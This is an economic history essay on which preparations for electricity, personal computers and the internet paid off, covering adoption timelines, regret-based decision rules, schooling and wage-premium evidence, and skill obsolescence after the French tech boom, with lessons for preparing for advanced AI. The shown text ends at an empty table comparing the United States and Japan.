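# Which preparations for electricity, computers and the web paid off, and what this suggests about preparing for advanced AI

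## How to tell whether a preparation paid off

Electricity, computers and the World Wide Web all reached paying customers well before they changed the American economy. In the meantime, students chose courses, manufacturers rebuilt their plants or kept the old ones running, investors paid for power stations and cables, and governments paid for lines and schools. Each of these was a preparation, meaning money or effort committed before it was clear how, or how fast, the technology would spread. Some preparations made their backers rich, some ruined them, and others did little for their backers but a great deal for everybody else. People now face the same kind of choice about advanced AI, which is why the old record attracts interest. That record is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because "paid off" can mean several things and partly because the surviving evidence is lopsided.

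### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call electricity, computing and the internet general-purpose technologies. The term comes from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) restates that paper's three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps getting better, which lowers costs for its users, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent.

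Jovanovic and Rousseau add that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so whether something counts as a general purpose technology is a matter of degree. By their measures, electricity spread more evenly across industries, while information technology improved faster and led to more invention. Lists of such technologies also tend to grow. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and chemical engineering alongside electricity, digital technology and the internet. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) looked at a longer list that ran from the waterwheel to the laser, and doubted that there had been so many revolutions.

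Pervasiveness is hard to use when deciding whether to prepare, because people can observe it only after a technology has spread. In 1885, electricity had spread almost nowhere. AI is further along than electricity was then. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, judges it a likely general-purpose technology, and Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, say it already qualifies.

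### How long the three technologies took

Thomas Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station in the United States, Pearl Street Station in New York, on September 4, 1882. It began with 59 customers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Electricity probably first drove machinery in a factory the next year (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). Progress still looked slow in 1899. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, reports that electricity then lit 3 percent of American homes and that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories.

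Twenty years later the motors' share was just over half, and by 1929 it was nearly 80 percent, according to David and Wright. Homes adopted electricity a little later. Esposito and Zhang estimate that roughly 40 percent had electric service around 1922, and Jovanovic and Rousseau put the share at nearly 70 percent by 1929, so the halfway point came in the mid-1920s.

Businesses had bought mainframe computers since the 1950s, but the first mass-market personal computers appeared in 1977. The share of US households with a computer rose from 8 percent in 1984 (Day, Janus and Davis 2005, *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*) to 51 percent in August 2000 (Newburger 2001, *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States*). The internet opened to commerce in 1995. Home internet access rose from 18 percent in 1997 to 50 percent in 2001 (Day, Janus and Davis 2005).

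| Technology | Start of the clock | Early share | Year it reached about half | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric drive in factories | 1883 | under 5% in 1899 | 1919 | 36 |
| Electricity in homes | 1882 | 3% in 1899 (lighting) | mid-1920s | a little over 40 |
| Personal computers in homes | 1977 | 8% in 1984 | 2000 | 23 |
| Internet in homes | 1995 | 18% in 1997 | 2001 | 6 |

Each technology in the last column appears to spread faster than the one before partly because of the start dates chosen. Jovanovic and Rousseau start electricity in 1894, around the opening of the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, and information technology in 1971, with Intel's first microprocessor. Measured from those dates, both took about thirty years to reach half of homes. The internet also had a head start because it ran on machines people already owned, and 56 percent of households had a computer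 by 2001.

Esposito and Zhang similarly measure AI's age from February 2019, starting with GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years later, 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, a level the internet had reached at about the same age. Firms have been slower than their workers to adopt AI, with 24 percent of US employers using it by October 2026.

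### Who gained, and how soon

Pearl Street proved that Edison's design worked and drew in investors, although it was a poor preparation if judged by its early accounts. It was not a financial success at first, but by the end of 1883 Edison had licensed stations from Shamokin, Pennsylvania, to Milan and St. Petersburg. More efficient plants later made Pearl Street obsolete, and the company closed it in 1895. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates that about 1,200 Americans worked as electricians in 1880. Its first direct count, in 1900, found 50,717, most of whom had put no money into Pearl Street.

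Economists separate the private return, which is the gain to the person or firm that pays for a preparation, from the social return, which is the gain to everyone. Where the social return is much larger, people who consider only their own interest will prepare too little, so there is a case for public funding. Some of the social return can go to other countries, as when American firms' early spending on electricity helped British industry. British factories adopted electricity late, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Yet David and Wright report that by the end of the 1930s British industry had essentially caught up with American industry in its use of electric power. They attribute the speed to Britain's position as a follower, which let it copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

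A preparation can also benefit the person who makes it much more than it benefits society. If a certificate only helps its holder get a job that somebody else would have done equally well, the holder earns more but society as a whole gains almost nothing.

The date of the assessment matters as much as who is counted. In the manufacturing figures that Devine reproduces, output per unit of capital fell by more than half between 1879 and 1919, from an index of 100 to 48.9. An audit of factory investment in 1919 would have found a poor record. By 1929 the index was back to 74.5, and by 1953 it stood at 118. Output per hour of work rose by 72 percent in the 1920s. Not all of these gains came from electricity. David and Wright stress that mass immigration from Europe ended in the same years and that real industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 percent, which gave firms other reasons to reorganise.

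A long-run gain can also come too late for the people who were harmed along the way. Kishtainy recounts that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept pace with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. The average gain over the whole century did not help a hand-loom weaver whose pay collapsed in the 1840s.

### Regret, robustness and the value of waiting

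All of this judges a preparation by how it turned out. A decision can be sensible and still turn out badly, so it also helps to ask what a person could reasonably have chosen beforehand. Decision theory offers a measure called regret: the gap between what an action yields and what the best available action would have yielded in the same circumstances. In symbols, if *w(c, s)* is the payoff of action *c* in scenario *s*, then

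regret of *c* in *s* = (the largest *w(d, s)* over all available actions *d*) − *w(c, s)*.

A cautious person who cannot assign probabilities to the scenarios can use the minimax-regret rule, which picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an action's maximum regret as the furthest it could fall short of the best action across all the scenarios.

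For example, a worker facing a new technology can train now for one specific job using it, learn broadly useful skills, or wait and retrain once the outcome is clear. Each cell shows an invented payoff in arbitrary units, followed by the regret in brackets.

| Action now | Spreads soon, in the expected form | Spreads soon, in another form | Stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise early | 10 (0) | −4 (9) | −5 (5) | 9 |
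| Learn broadly | 6 (4) | 5 (0) | −1 (1) | **4** |
| Wait | 1 (9) | 2 (3) | 0 (0) | 9 |

Learning broadly has the smallest maximum regret, at 4. It is the best action in only one of the three scenarios, but it comes close to the best in the other two. Specialists do badly in the middle column. The Pearl Street power station, for example, was a correct bet on electricity, but better plant designs still overtook it.

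Other rules lead to different choices. The maximin rule favours the action with the least bad worst payoff, which here is waiting, because waiting never loses anything. Someone willing to use probabilities might specialise, because that has the highest average payoff if the first scenario is more than about 62 percent likely and the second and third are equally likely. Minimax regret therefore suits people who distrust their own forecasts, but using it can mean a lower average payoff when the forecasts are good.

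It also has a known flaw. Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that the rule can break an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, according to lecture material from cemmap, a research centre for microdata methods. The axiom says that adding an option nobody picks should not change the choice among the rest. Adding a fourth action to the worker's table shows how the rule can break it. The new action is a large bet against the technology, with a payoff of −8 if the technology spreads in either form and 9 if it stalls. This raises the best payoff in the last column to 9. The largest regret from learning broadly rises to 10, while that from waiting stays at 9 and that from the new bet is 18. The rule now favours waiting, although nobody wants the bet. Its result therefore depends on which actions were included in the table, as well as on which scenarios.

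Two common policy terms, "no-regret" and "robust", differ from regret in the technical sense. A no-regret preparation leaves its maker at least as well off as doing nothing would in every scenario considered. It can still carry regret in the technical sense, because another action might have done better. Learning broadly just misses the no-regret standard because it loses 1 if the technology stalls. It would pass if the same skills brought in at least 1 extra in ordinary work. Learning broadly does meet the looser standard for a robust preparation, which is to do well in most scenarios and lose little in the rest.

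Current AI policy mostly aims for robustness. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined long-term scenarios for the US economy and federal debt and concluded that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a workshop where 46 participants looked for actions worth taking in either of two AI futures. Fist, Khan and colleagues use the looser standard of low regret in the title of their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

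Economists call the value of being able to decide later, when more is known, option value. If the three scenarios are equally likely, learning broadly averages 3.3. A worker who could see the outcome first, and lose nothing by the delay, would choose correctly every time and average 5, so the option would be worth about 1.7. In the table, though, waiting averages only 1, because the late starter has missed the good years.

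Whether it is wise to wait depends on how quickly the harm from delay grows. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the steep fall in computer prices, at least a hundred times faster than the fall in electricity prices, may have made it optimal to buy later, though they leave the question open. Britain electrified late and caught up on equipment within a few years, but its manufacturing productivity grew far more slowly than America's had in the 1920s. The economist Anton Korinek told CDO Magazine that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." His case against waiting depends on how reliable that forecast is.

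### Why the record flatters the people who prepared

People tend to remember the investments that succeeded. Pearl Street got a plaque in 1917, and one of its dynamos is in a museum in Michigan, while a company that strung wires for a system nobody bought left much less behind. This causes survivorship bias, which can greatly distort estimates of what preparation returned. Suppose 100 investors each put $10,000 into young electrical companies, and five get back $100,000 each while the rest get nothing. As a group, they have lost half of their $1 million. A historian who studied only the companies still in business would see just the five investors who got back ten times what they put in.

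A study can avoid counting only the survivors by listing everyone at the start and including those who fail. Esposito and Zhang do this for American employers in the computing era, following every firm that entered in a given year, including those that later closed. After five years, each year's entrants together still had about 80 percent of the payroll jobs they began with. Counting only the surviving firms would have missed the jobs lost when the others closed.

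Early adopters also differed from other people before they adopted anything, a problem known as selection bias. Day and colleagues found that in 2003, 95 percent of families with incomes of $100,000 or more had a computer, against 41 percent of those below $25,000. Children with a computer at home probably did better at school than children without one, but they would probably have done better even if neither group had a computer. Among households without internet access, 39 percent said they did not need it or were not interested. They may have been wrong, but the gains of keen adopters are a poor guide to what those households would have gained.

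Factories, too, adopted electricity early when it suited their work. Devine explains that printers and clothing and textile makers electrified first because they needed cleanliness, steady speed and easy control. In 1889 printing and publishing had over a quarter of all the electric motor capacity in manufacturing. The ranking of industries by their use of electricity then changed little for decades. Jovanovic and Rousseau calculate a correlation of 0.80 between the rankings of 1889 and 1954. Either lasting differences between industries or a lasting advantage from starting early could produce that pattern, and we can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

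Three technologies are also a small sample, and they are not independent, since the web needed computers and computers needed electricity. Even if they were independent, three successes would be weak evidence, because a kind of preparation that works half the time would work all three times in one case out of eight. David and Wright find the comparison between the dynamo and the computer useful, but they warn that a resemblance between two adoption curves is more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of the same causes. A technology's path depends on private actions and public decisions that nobody has yet taken.

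Comparisons within a single technology offer more cases, because thousands of towns, firms and families adopted it at different times. They still suffer from selection unless something unrelated to the adopters' own prospects determined who went first, which researchers call a natural experiment. Suppose a government runs a power line through a valley to join two cities, and the towns along the route get cheap electricity only because of where they are. If average wages rise from 100 to 130 in those towns, and from 100 to 118 in similar towns off the route, the estimated effect of the line is 12. Subtracting the second increase from the first removes whatever raised wages everywhere. Studies of early electrification in Switzerland similarly rely on geography, comparing places according to whether their rivers happened to suit generators.

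The estimate of 12 holds only if wages in both groups would have risen equally without the line. It can also overstate the gain to the country as a whole. If the towns on the line grew by drawing workshops away from their neighbours, part of the 12 is a transfer.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, also objects that a natural experiment measures the effect on the people the accident reached, while a government usually wants to know the effect on some other population. Manski recommends reporting the range of effects the data can credibly support, even when it is wide, and then choosing a policy by minimax regret.

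## What individuals learned: general schooling and early specialisation

The worker in the regret table could learn broadly, specialise early or wait. People faced similar choices as electricity and computers spread, and for two groups the records are good enough to use measured payoffs instead of invented ones. One group went to high school in Iowa before 1915, when electric motors supplied less than half of the power in American factories. The other took skilled jobs in the French technology sector during the boom of the late 1990s.

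### The high school movement

In 1900, 6 percent of American 17-year-olds graduated from secondary school. The share reached 30 percent by 1930 and about half by 1940. This expansion, which historians call the high school movement, accelerated around 1910, and farm states were among its leaders. Iowa had 140 secondary schools in 1890 and 805 in 1914. A 1913 state law required any school district without a high school to pay the fees of local children who attended one elsewhere.

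Nobody founded these schools to prepare children for the electric motor. Goldin and Katz (2000), in *Education and Income in the Early Twentieth Century*, explain that farming increasingly required some knowledge of chemistry, botany, accounting and electricity. Many parents also expected that their children would have to leave farming, and schooling was the most useful thing parents could give them.

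Unusually good evidence of what the schooling was worth comes from Iowa, where census takers asked residents about both their education and their income in 1915, 25 years before national census takers did. Goldin and Katz collected the cards of almost 60,000 people and compared the earnings of workers who had different amounts of schooling but were similar in potential work experience, race and birthplace. Their "return" to a year of high school is the percentage by which each extra year raised earnings. It does not account for the cost of attending, which was mainly the wages a pupil gave up.

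| Iowans aged 18 to 34 in 1915 | Extra earnings per year of high school |
|---|---|
| All men | 12.0% |
| Men in farming | 13.2% |
| Men outside farming | 11.4% |
| Men in blue-collar jobs | 9.1% |
| Men in white-collar jobs | 8.3% |
| Unmarried women | 10.1% |

Outside farming, the overall return to schooling was higher than the return within either blue-collar or white-collar work, because schooling also helped men move from blue-collar to white-collar jobs. Among men of all working ages, about half of the return came from entering a better-paid occupation and half from earning more within the same occupation. For young women, nearly all of the return came from access to clerical work and teaching.

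At 11 percent a year, four years of schooling raise pay by about 52 percent. If pay stays flat over a career and a pupil gives up a full adult wage for those four years, the graduate catches up in total earnings after a little under eight years of work and stays ahead for the rest of a career. Few 14-year-olds could have earned an adult wage, so graduates probably caught up sooner.

The result for farmers is the most surprising, and county figures support it. In 1915, counties where the share of adults with some high school or college was 4.3 percentage points higher produced crops worth 5.6 percent more per farm, after allowing for machinery, land and soil. Few of these better-educated farmers had studied agriculture at school. They had learned algebra, biology, chemistry and bookkeeping, and Goldin and Katz think this helped them take up new methods sooner. In Iowa, for example, better-educated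 farmers planted hybrid corn earlier than their neighbours in the late 1920s and early 1930s.

Goldin and Katz cannot rule out that the children who went to high school would have done well anyway. But their estimates hardly changed when they controlled for church affiliation, national origin and whether the parents were immigrants, and most pupils came from families headed by neither a high school graduate nor a white-collar worker. For many children, the obstacle was distance from a school. Selection therefore probably explains only a modest part of the return.

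The return fell as graduates became more common. Among Iowa men in full-year work outside farming, a year of high school added about 9 percent to earnings in 1915, 6 or 7 percent in 1939 and under 5 percent in 1959. Economists often describe this as a race between technology and education. Deming (2023), in *Multidimensional Human Capital and the Wage Structure*, sets out the standard model. Let *H* and *L* be the numbers of more and less educated workers, *w* their wages, and *A* how productive technology makes each group. Then

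ln(*w*<sub>H</sub> / *w*<sub>L</sub>) = ((σ − 1) / σ) ln(*A*<sub>H</sub> / *A*<sub>L</sub>) − (1 / σ) ln(*H* / *L*).

Here σ measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. Nearly all estimates put σ above 1. In that case, technology that favours educated workers raises their relative pay, and a larger supply of them lowers it. Katz and Murphy estimated σ at 1.4 for American college and high school graduates between 1963 and 1987. At that value, a 10 percent rise in *H*/*L* lowers the relative wage of educated workers by about 7 percent if technology does not change.

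Early graduates therefore earned more partly because they were scarce, so their private return is a poor forecast of what the same diploma will earn once everybody has one. The social return does not necessarily shrink in the same way. Goldin and Katz suggest that the rapid growth in skills between 1910 and 1940 may have stopped new technology from widening inequality.

The 1939 figure also leaves out one of the main benefits of schooling, protection against unemployment, because it covers only people who had worked all year. Unemployment was about 17 percent, and the better educated were more likely to keep their jobs. Counting that protection adds four or five percentage points to the premium for a year of schooling. Schooling is clearly attractive to someone preparing for an uncertain future, because a qualification gains value in a depression.

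Some of the gains from the schooling that Iowa's taxpayers funded left the state. By 1910 slightly more than half of Iowa-born men in nonfarm occupations lived in other states. In 1913 the farm journal *Wallace's Farmer* complained that town schools gave children "ideas that take them ultimately away from the farm." Being able to leave was part of what the children gained from school. In 1939 a year of schooling added 8.8 percent to the earnings of all Iowa-born men, but only 6.6 percent to those of men who had stayed in Iowa.

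### What electrified factories wanted from a graduate

High school would have had little to do with electricity if it had trained only clerks, so Goldin and Katz, in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, looked for a connection among factory workers. They matched the schooling of young blue-collar men in the 1940 census, the first to record schooling nationally, to each industry's use of machinery and electricity between 1909 and 1929.

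Across manufacturing, 27.6 percent of these men had completed twelve or more years of school. The share was 52.7 percent in aircraft, 43.3 percent in petroleum refining and 40.5 percent in electrical machinery, but 10.8 percent in cotton mills. In industries that made their product in a continuous flow or in large batches, such as dairies and paint works, it was 36.0 percent, compared with 27.1 percent in the rest of manufacturing.

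Industries that bought more of their power as electricity employed more high school graduates. When purchased electricity's share of an industry's power was 18 percentage points higher, the share of high school graduates among its young blue-collar workers was 3.6 points higher, even after allowing for how fast the industry was growing. Total power use had no such relationship with education. Industries that relied more on purchased electricity also paid better. In 1929 the difference in purchased electricity between margarine making and lumber corresponded to a wage gap of about 23 percent.

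Goldin and Katz offer a plausible account of why. Electric conveyors, cranes and trucks replaced men who had carried things, as did unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Labourers fell from 23.6 percent of manufacturing employment in 1910 to 14.3 percent in 1940. But the faster, hotter-running machines needed more people to install, adjust and repair them. Able workers had once picked up the necessary algebra, geometry and mechanical drawing on the job, but high schools now taught these subjects to large numbers of teenagers. In job descriptions, employers asked for people who could interpret drawings, mix chemicals from formulas or choose the right size of electric wire. Printers also considered a little Latin and Greek helpful.

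This is weaker evidence than the Iowa returns. It compares industries rather than people, since the young men of 1940 were not the workers of 1909. Goldin and Katz also say they have no hard evidence for why purchased electricity mattered, and industries that bought their power may simply have had newer factories. Still, it fits the Iowa results for blue-collar workers in a state with little advanced industry. Small-town high schools already taught what workers needed to know to keep an electrical plant running, although designing one took an engineering degree.

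### The wage premium for computer users

By the 1980s most Americans had finished high school, and those worried about new technology could learn a more specific skill, how to use a computer. The share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from 24.6 percent in 1984 to 37.4 percent in 1989. Krueger's *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (working paper 1991, final version 1993) estimated how much more these workers earned for using one.

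In 1989, computer users earned 38 percent more per hour than non-users. When Krueger compared people with similar education, experience, sex, union status and other characteristics, the gap shrank to about 21 percent. Comparing people within the same broad occupation reduced it to about 18 percent, and within finer occupations to about 14 percent. When he also compared people within the same industry, it fell to 11 percent. Krueger summarised the premium as roughly 10 to 15 percent and tentatively concluded that using a computer might itself raise pay.

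Krueger had a reasonable argument against the objection that firms gave computers to their best workers first. If they had, wider computer use should have brought in weaker workers and lowered the premium, but the premium rose slightly between 1984 and 1989. However, a rise in what employers paid for office workers' unmeasured talents could have hidden a decline. There is also a hint of selection in Krueger's own results. Electronic mail carried the largest premium of any computer task, which he attributed to its popularity with senior executives.

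*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1996; journal version 1997) tested the wage premium for computer use with German surveys that had also asked workers about many other tools. The premium for computer use in Germany was similar to the American one, rising from about 11 percent in 1979 to 17 percent in 1991–92. But the same method also gave a premium of 11 to 13 percent for using a pen or pencil at work, 12 to 14 percent for using a telephone and 10 percent for sitting down. Workers who used hammers, screwdrivers and other hand tools earned about 10 percent less than those who did not.

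Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for that skill. The higher pay of workers who use pencils must reflect something else, such as the kind of job they do or an ability that the surveys did not measure, and the same may be true of workers who use computers. Comparing people within detailed occupations reduced these pay premiums but did not remove them.

DiNardo and Pischke then distinguished between knowing about computers and using one at work. In 1979, about two-thirds of the Germans who said they had computer skills did not use a computer at work, yet they earned about 14 percent more than similar workers without those skills. When the analysis included both knowledge and use, most of the wage premium was associated with knowledge. The premium could be a reward for a scarce skill, though it would be odd for employers to pay for a skill they were not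 using. People who had taught themselves about computers in the 1970s may also have been unusually enterprising in other ways. Among people with the same computer knowledge, pencil users still earned more.

This reply refutes the inference that a worker who learns to use a computer can expect a raise of 10 to 15 percent. It does not show that the true gain was zero, since a biased estimate can still contain a real effect. When DiNardo and Pischke included all the office tools in the same regression, computer use still had a wage premium of 7 to 13 percent, among the largest of the tools. The reply also does not show that computers had no effect on wages. Computers could have made good judgement or clear writing more valuable, raising the pay of people who already had those abilities without rewarding anyone for learning to operate a computer.

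Fairlie and Bahr (2018) ran an experiment, which can separate the possibilities better than another survey. They gave computers to randomly chosen community college students in California and traced their later earnings through state records. They found no evidence that the computers raised earnings, although their estimates were imprecise. Computers were common enough by then that students without one at home could probably practise elsewhere. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of owning a widely available tool than about the effect of learning a rare skill in 1979.

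### Starting a career in a technology boom

Choosing a technical career commits a person for years, far longer than the weeks it takes to learn to operate a tool. The choice looked easy during the late 1990s boom, when the share of skilled newcomers to the French labour market who took their first job in information and communication technology rose from 17 percent to 31 percent. The share fell back to 19 percent after the boom ended.

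In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, Hombert and Matray (2019) compared skilled workers in France who entered the technology sector between 1998 and 2001 with skilled workers of the same sex, age and broad occupation who entered other sectors in the same years. They used pay reports that employers must file, in which researchers can follow a sample of one worker in 24 from job to job. The technology entrants started on 4.6 percent higher pay. They were still 3.0 percent ahead in 2002, but 2.5 percent behind by 2006, 5.1 percent by 2010 and 6.2 percent by 2015.

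Easy hiring during the boom may have drawn in weaker candidates, whose shortcomings showed only after it ended. To test this, Hombert and Matray looked at people who joined the sector just before the boom and so could not have been chasing it. They also looked at people who joined just after it, to see whether technology firms had simply started to pay poorly.

| Years of entry | Technology pay relative to other sectors at entry | In 2015 |
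|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996, before the boom | about equal | 6.2% lower |
| 1998–2001, during the boom | 4.6% higher | 6.2% lower |
| 2003–2005, after the boom | 2.2% lower | no significant difference |

The earlier group's premium peaked at 6.7 percent during the boom, but the group then lost just as much ground as the boom entrants, which is hard to attribute to weak recruits. A lasting slump in demand for technology workers is also an unlikely cause, because the later group caught up with its peers. Both groups that lost ground had worked in the sector during the boom.

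The spread of outcomes also suggests that weak recruits don't explain the losses. The whole distribution of wage growth shifted down, by 10.5 percent at the 10th percentile and 12.1 percent at the 75th. If the boom had just added less able people to a normal intake, the drop should have been largest among people with the slowest wage growth. The drop at the 75th percentile also counts against the idea that a few people made large gains while most lost out. Hombert and Matray found similar losses among people who had started at fast-growing firms and at the French offices of American companies.

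Job loss in the crash explains little of the slower wage growth among boom entrants. They were 4.6 percentage points more likely than people in other sectors to move to a lower-paid job within four years, but 8.8 of the 10.5 points by which their wage growth lagged came from slower raises while they stayed in a job. Those still with their first employer in 2015 had fallen 8.1 points behind comparable workers who stayed with theirs in other sectors.

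The remaining explanation is that their skills went out of date. Technical staff bore the loss, while managers and business staff who started in the same sector had no significant loss. The loss was larger at firms with a higher share of technical staff. Hombert and Matray did not observe skills directly, so obsolescence is an inference, but it explains more of this pattern than the rival explanations do.

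In the latest version of *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Hombert and Matray (2026) add that investors had put a disproportionate share of their money into the firms whose workers' productivity later fell the most. High starting salaries in such a boom partly reflect how easily employers can raise money, and a graduate can infer little from them about how long the skills will stay valuable.

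### What the choice cost over a career

The 5 percent pay gain was short, and the 6 percent loss that followed outweighed it. Suppose a French technology worker starts in 2000 and works for 40 years, while the comparison worker earns the same real amount every year. If the pay gap moves in a straight line between the published figures, the technology worker is ahead by a total of 13 percent of one year's pay by the end of 2004. Over the next eleven years, the losses add up to 49 percent of a year's pay.

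Nobody can observe the rest of this career yet, so the table shows two assumptions about it. Discounting at 5 percent a year gives less weight to money received later.

| After 2015 | Effect on career earnings, undiscounted | Discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes at once | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| The gap stays at 6.2% | −4.6% | −3.2% |

These figures may understate the loss. Hombert and Matray added up what people actually earned by 2015 and found a discounted loss of 4.3 percent, or about €18,400 in 2000 prices. The straight-line method gives only 1.4 percent for the same years. It uses pay in full-time jobs that lasted at least six months, whereas the direct total also includes part-time work and short jobs, so the difference probably reflects more time outside steady employment. Some of the measured loss may be unrecorded income, because the records do not cover people who moved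 abroad or who paid themselves only dividends from their own company. If the 4.3 percent is correct and the gap stays at 6.2 percent after 2015, the discounted career loss is about 5 percent.

A loss of 1 to 5 percent is manageable for people in well-paid professions. Some would knowingly accept it, since the extra money came in their twenties, when they might have had debts to repay or a home to buy. The loss is also relative to other skilled workers, so it isn't evidence against learning a technical subject instead of learning nothing.

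Not every specialist lost out. Those who joined after the boom caught up. Technical workers who had become managers in their original industry by 2015 saw their wages grow 22 percent more than other technical workers, and boom entrants were no less likely than later ones to be promoted this way. The people promoted probably had other strengths, so a typical programmer could not have expected the same gain from moving into management. The records do not show who kept retraining. Some people surely did, but even the boom entrants whose pay grew fastest lagged behind their counterparts in other sectors, so retraining does not seem to have made up the loss for any large group.

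Hombert and Matray (2020) point out in *Beware of tech bubbles* that the tech boom could have raised productivity across the economy even though the people who built it did not receive the gains.

### How long technical training lasts

American graduates show a similar pattern to the one in the French boom, but in calmer times. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers changed the skills they asked for. They found that graduates in technology-heavy subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage that declines rapidly. An earlier version of their work estimated that this advantage fell by more than half within the first decade of working life for those with applied science and engineering degrees.

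Deming and Noray explain the shrinking earnings premium for technical graduates by how skills build up and become outdated. Workers gain skill through experience but lose some of it when the skills their job requires change. In a slow-changing occupation experience keeps accumulating, while in a fast-changing one a new graduate may know the current tools better than somebody ten years older. Deming and Noray also found that technical graduates tend to leave the fastest-changing occupations as they gain experience. Even so, a graduate who earns more than others for ten years and the same afterwards has earned more overall.

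School systems face the same trade-off when they decide how early to train teenagers for a particular trade. In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle*, Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2017) compared people with vocational and general education in eleven countries. Those with vocational education found work more easily when young but were less likely to be employed later in life. The pattern was strongest in countries that rely heavily on apprenticeships. Most of the evidence compares older and younger people at a single date, so the finding depends on vocational and general pupils having differed in much the same way across generations. An apprenticeship may still be the right choice for a teenager who would otherwise leave school without a qualification, and retraining can offset some of the later disadvantage.

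Old skills do not always keep losing value. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) matched job advertisements to workers' résumés to measure the gap between the skills firms wanted and those workers had. The gap was wide when firms first adopted a technology, narrowed as both sides adjusted, and widened again when the technology grew old but firms still depended on it. Specialists may therefore be scarce both at the beginning and near the end. Planning a career around the second shortage is risky, because many firms that keep old systems running have poor prospects for growth. The paper also found shortages of people who could manage and coordinate the work, abilities that are less tied to any one generation of technology.

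### Computing graduates and AI skills

Young programmers have recently faced a different problem, getting started at all. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025, while employment among older developers held up. AI that can do much of a beginner's coding is one likely cause. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring spree may also have contributed, and these causes are difficult to separate.

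The timing makes this harsher for the individual than the French case, where entrants earned higher pay for several years before their skills lost value. A student who chose computer science in 2021 because programmers were in demand could have graduated in 2025, after the job market had weakened, and never received the early premium.

Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements, reported in 2025 that postings which mentioned at least one AI skill offered salaries 28 percent higher than postings which mentioned none. As with the computer premium of the 1980s, the skills themselves may not explain all of the difference, because advertisements that ask for AI skills may also ask for more experience or a better degree.

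DiNardo and Pischke's point about scarcity also applies to generative AI. Nearly half of employed American adults already use it for their jobs, so simply knowing how to use it cannot stay rare for long. A lasting premium is more likely to go to people who know a field well enough to tell when the AI's answer is wrong.

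## Engineering education and the places that adopted early

A country can gain from training technical workers even when the workers, like those in the French technology boom, do not. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries have pulled ahead or stalled because of such gains. He thinks a technological revolution favours the country that trains ordinary engineers most widely, and that being first to invent matters much less.

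### Why ordinary engineers might matter more than inventors

Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), the basis of his 2024 book, starts from the premise that a general-purpose technology raises a country's productivity only after firms in many industries adopt it, which takes decades. Advanced economies can copy each other's inventions fairly quickly, so the inventor's lead is short. Putting an invention to use in a dairy or an insurance office takes longer, because someone has to adapt it to each trade. A country needs many people with a sound grasp of standard methods to do this work. Ding's example is the zero-knowledge proof, a way to show that you know a secret without revealing it. A few theorists discovered it, but it protects people's data only once programmers build it into everyday software.

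Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the schools, courses and professional bodies that produce these people. In industrial Britain it included night lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age it meant degrees in computer science. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI*, he concluded that governments should invest more in "widening the pool of general electrical engineers", invest less in producing the top experts, and strengthen the links between universities and industry.

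Ding's main American case concerns machine tools. The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914, but factories had barely begun to use electric motors by 1899, so he argues that electricity came too late to explain the change. He credits the tools that let factories make interchangeable parts, and the mechanical engineers who carried them from one industry to another. European science was more advanced, but Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, and Germany taught its many engineers theory that had little connection with its factories. The Morrill Act funded American land-grant universities to teach the mechanical arts, and many set up engineering courses. The case therefore supports wide technical training, but it isn't direct evidence about preparing for electricity.

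The older theory is that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits until its rivals catch up. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers have led through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." In the 1980s, Japan looked like the next country to rise this way.

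### The United States and Japan in computing

Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers feared Japan would overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Experts mostly agreed. In 1990 the US Department of Commerce projected that the country would trail Japan in most of twelve emerging technologies before 2000.

Japan won much of the electronics market, but its economy stalled in the 1990s while American productivity growth accelerated. Ding traces the difference to the industries that used computers, especially services, where productivity grew faster in the United States. In the industries that made computers and electronics, productivity grew at a similar pace in both countries.

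| Measure | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
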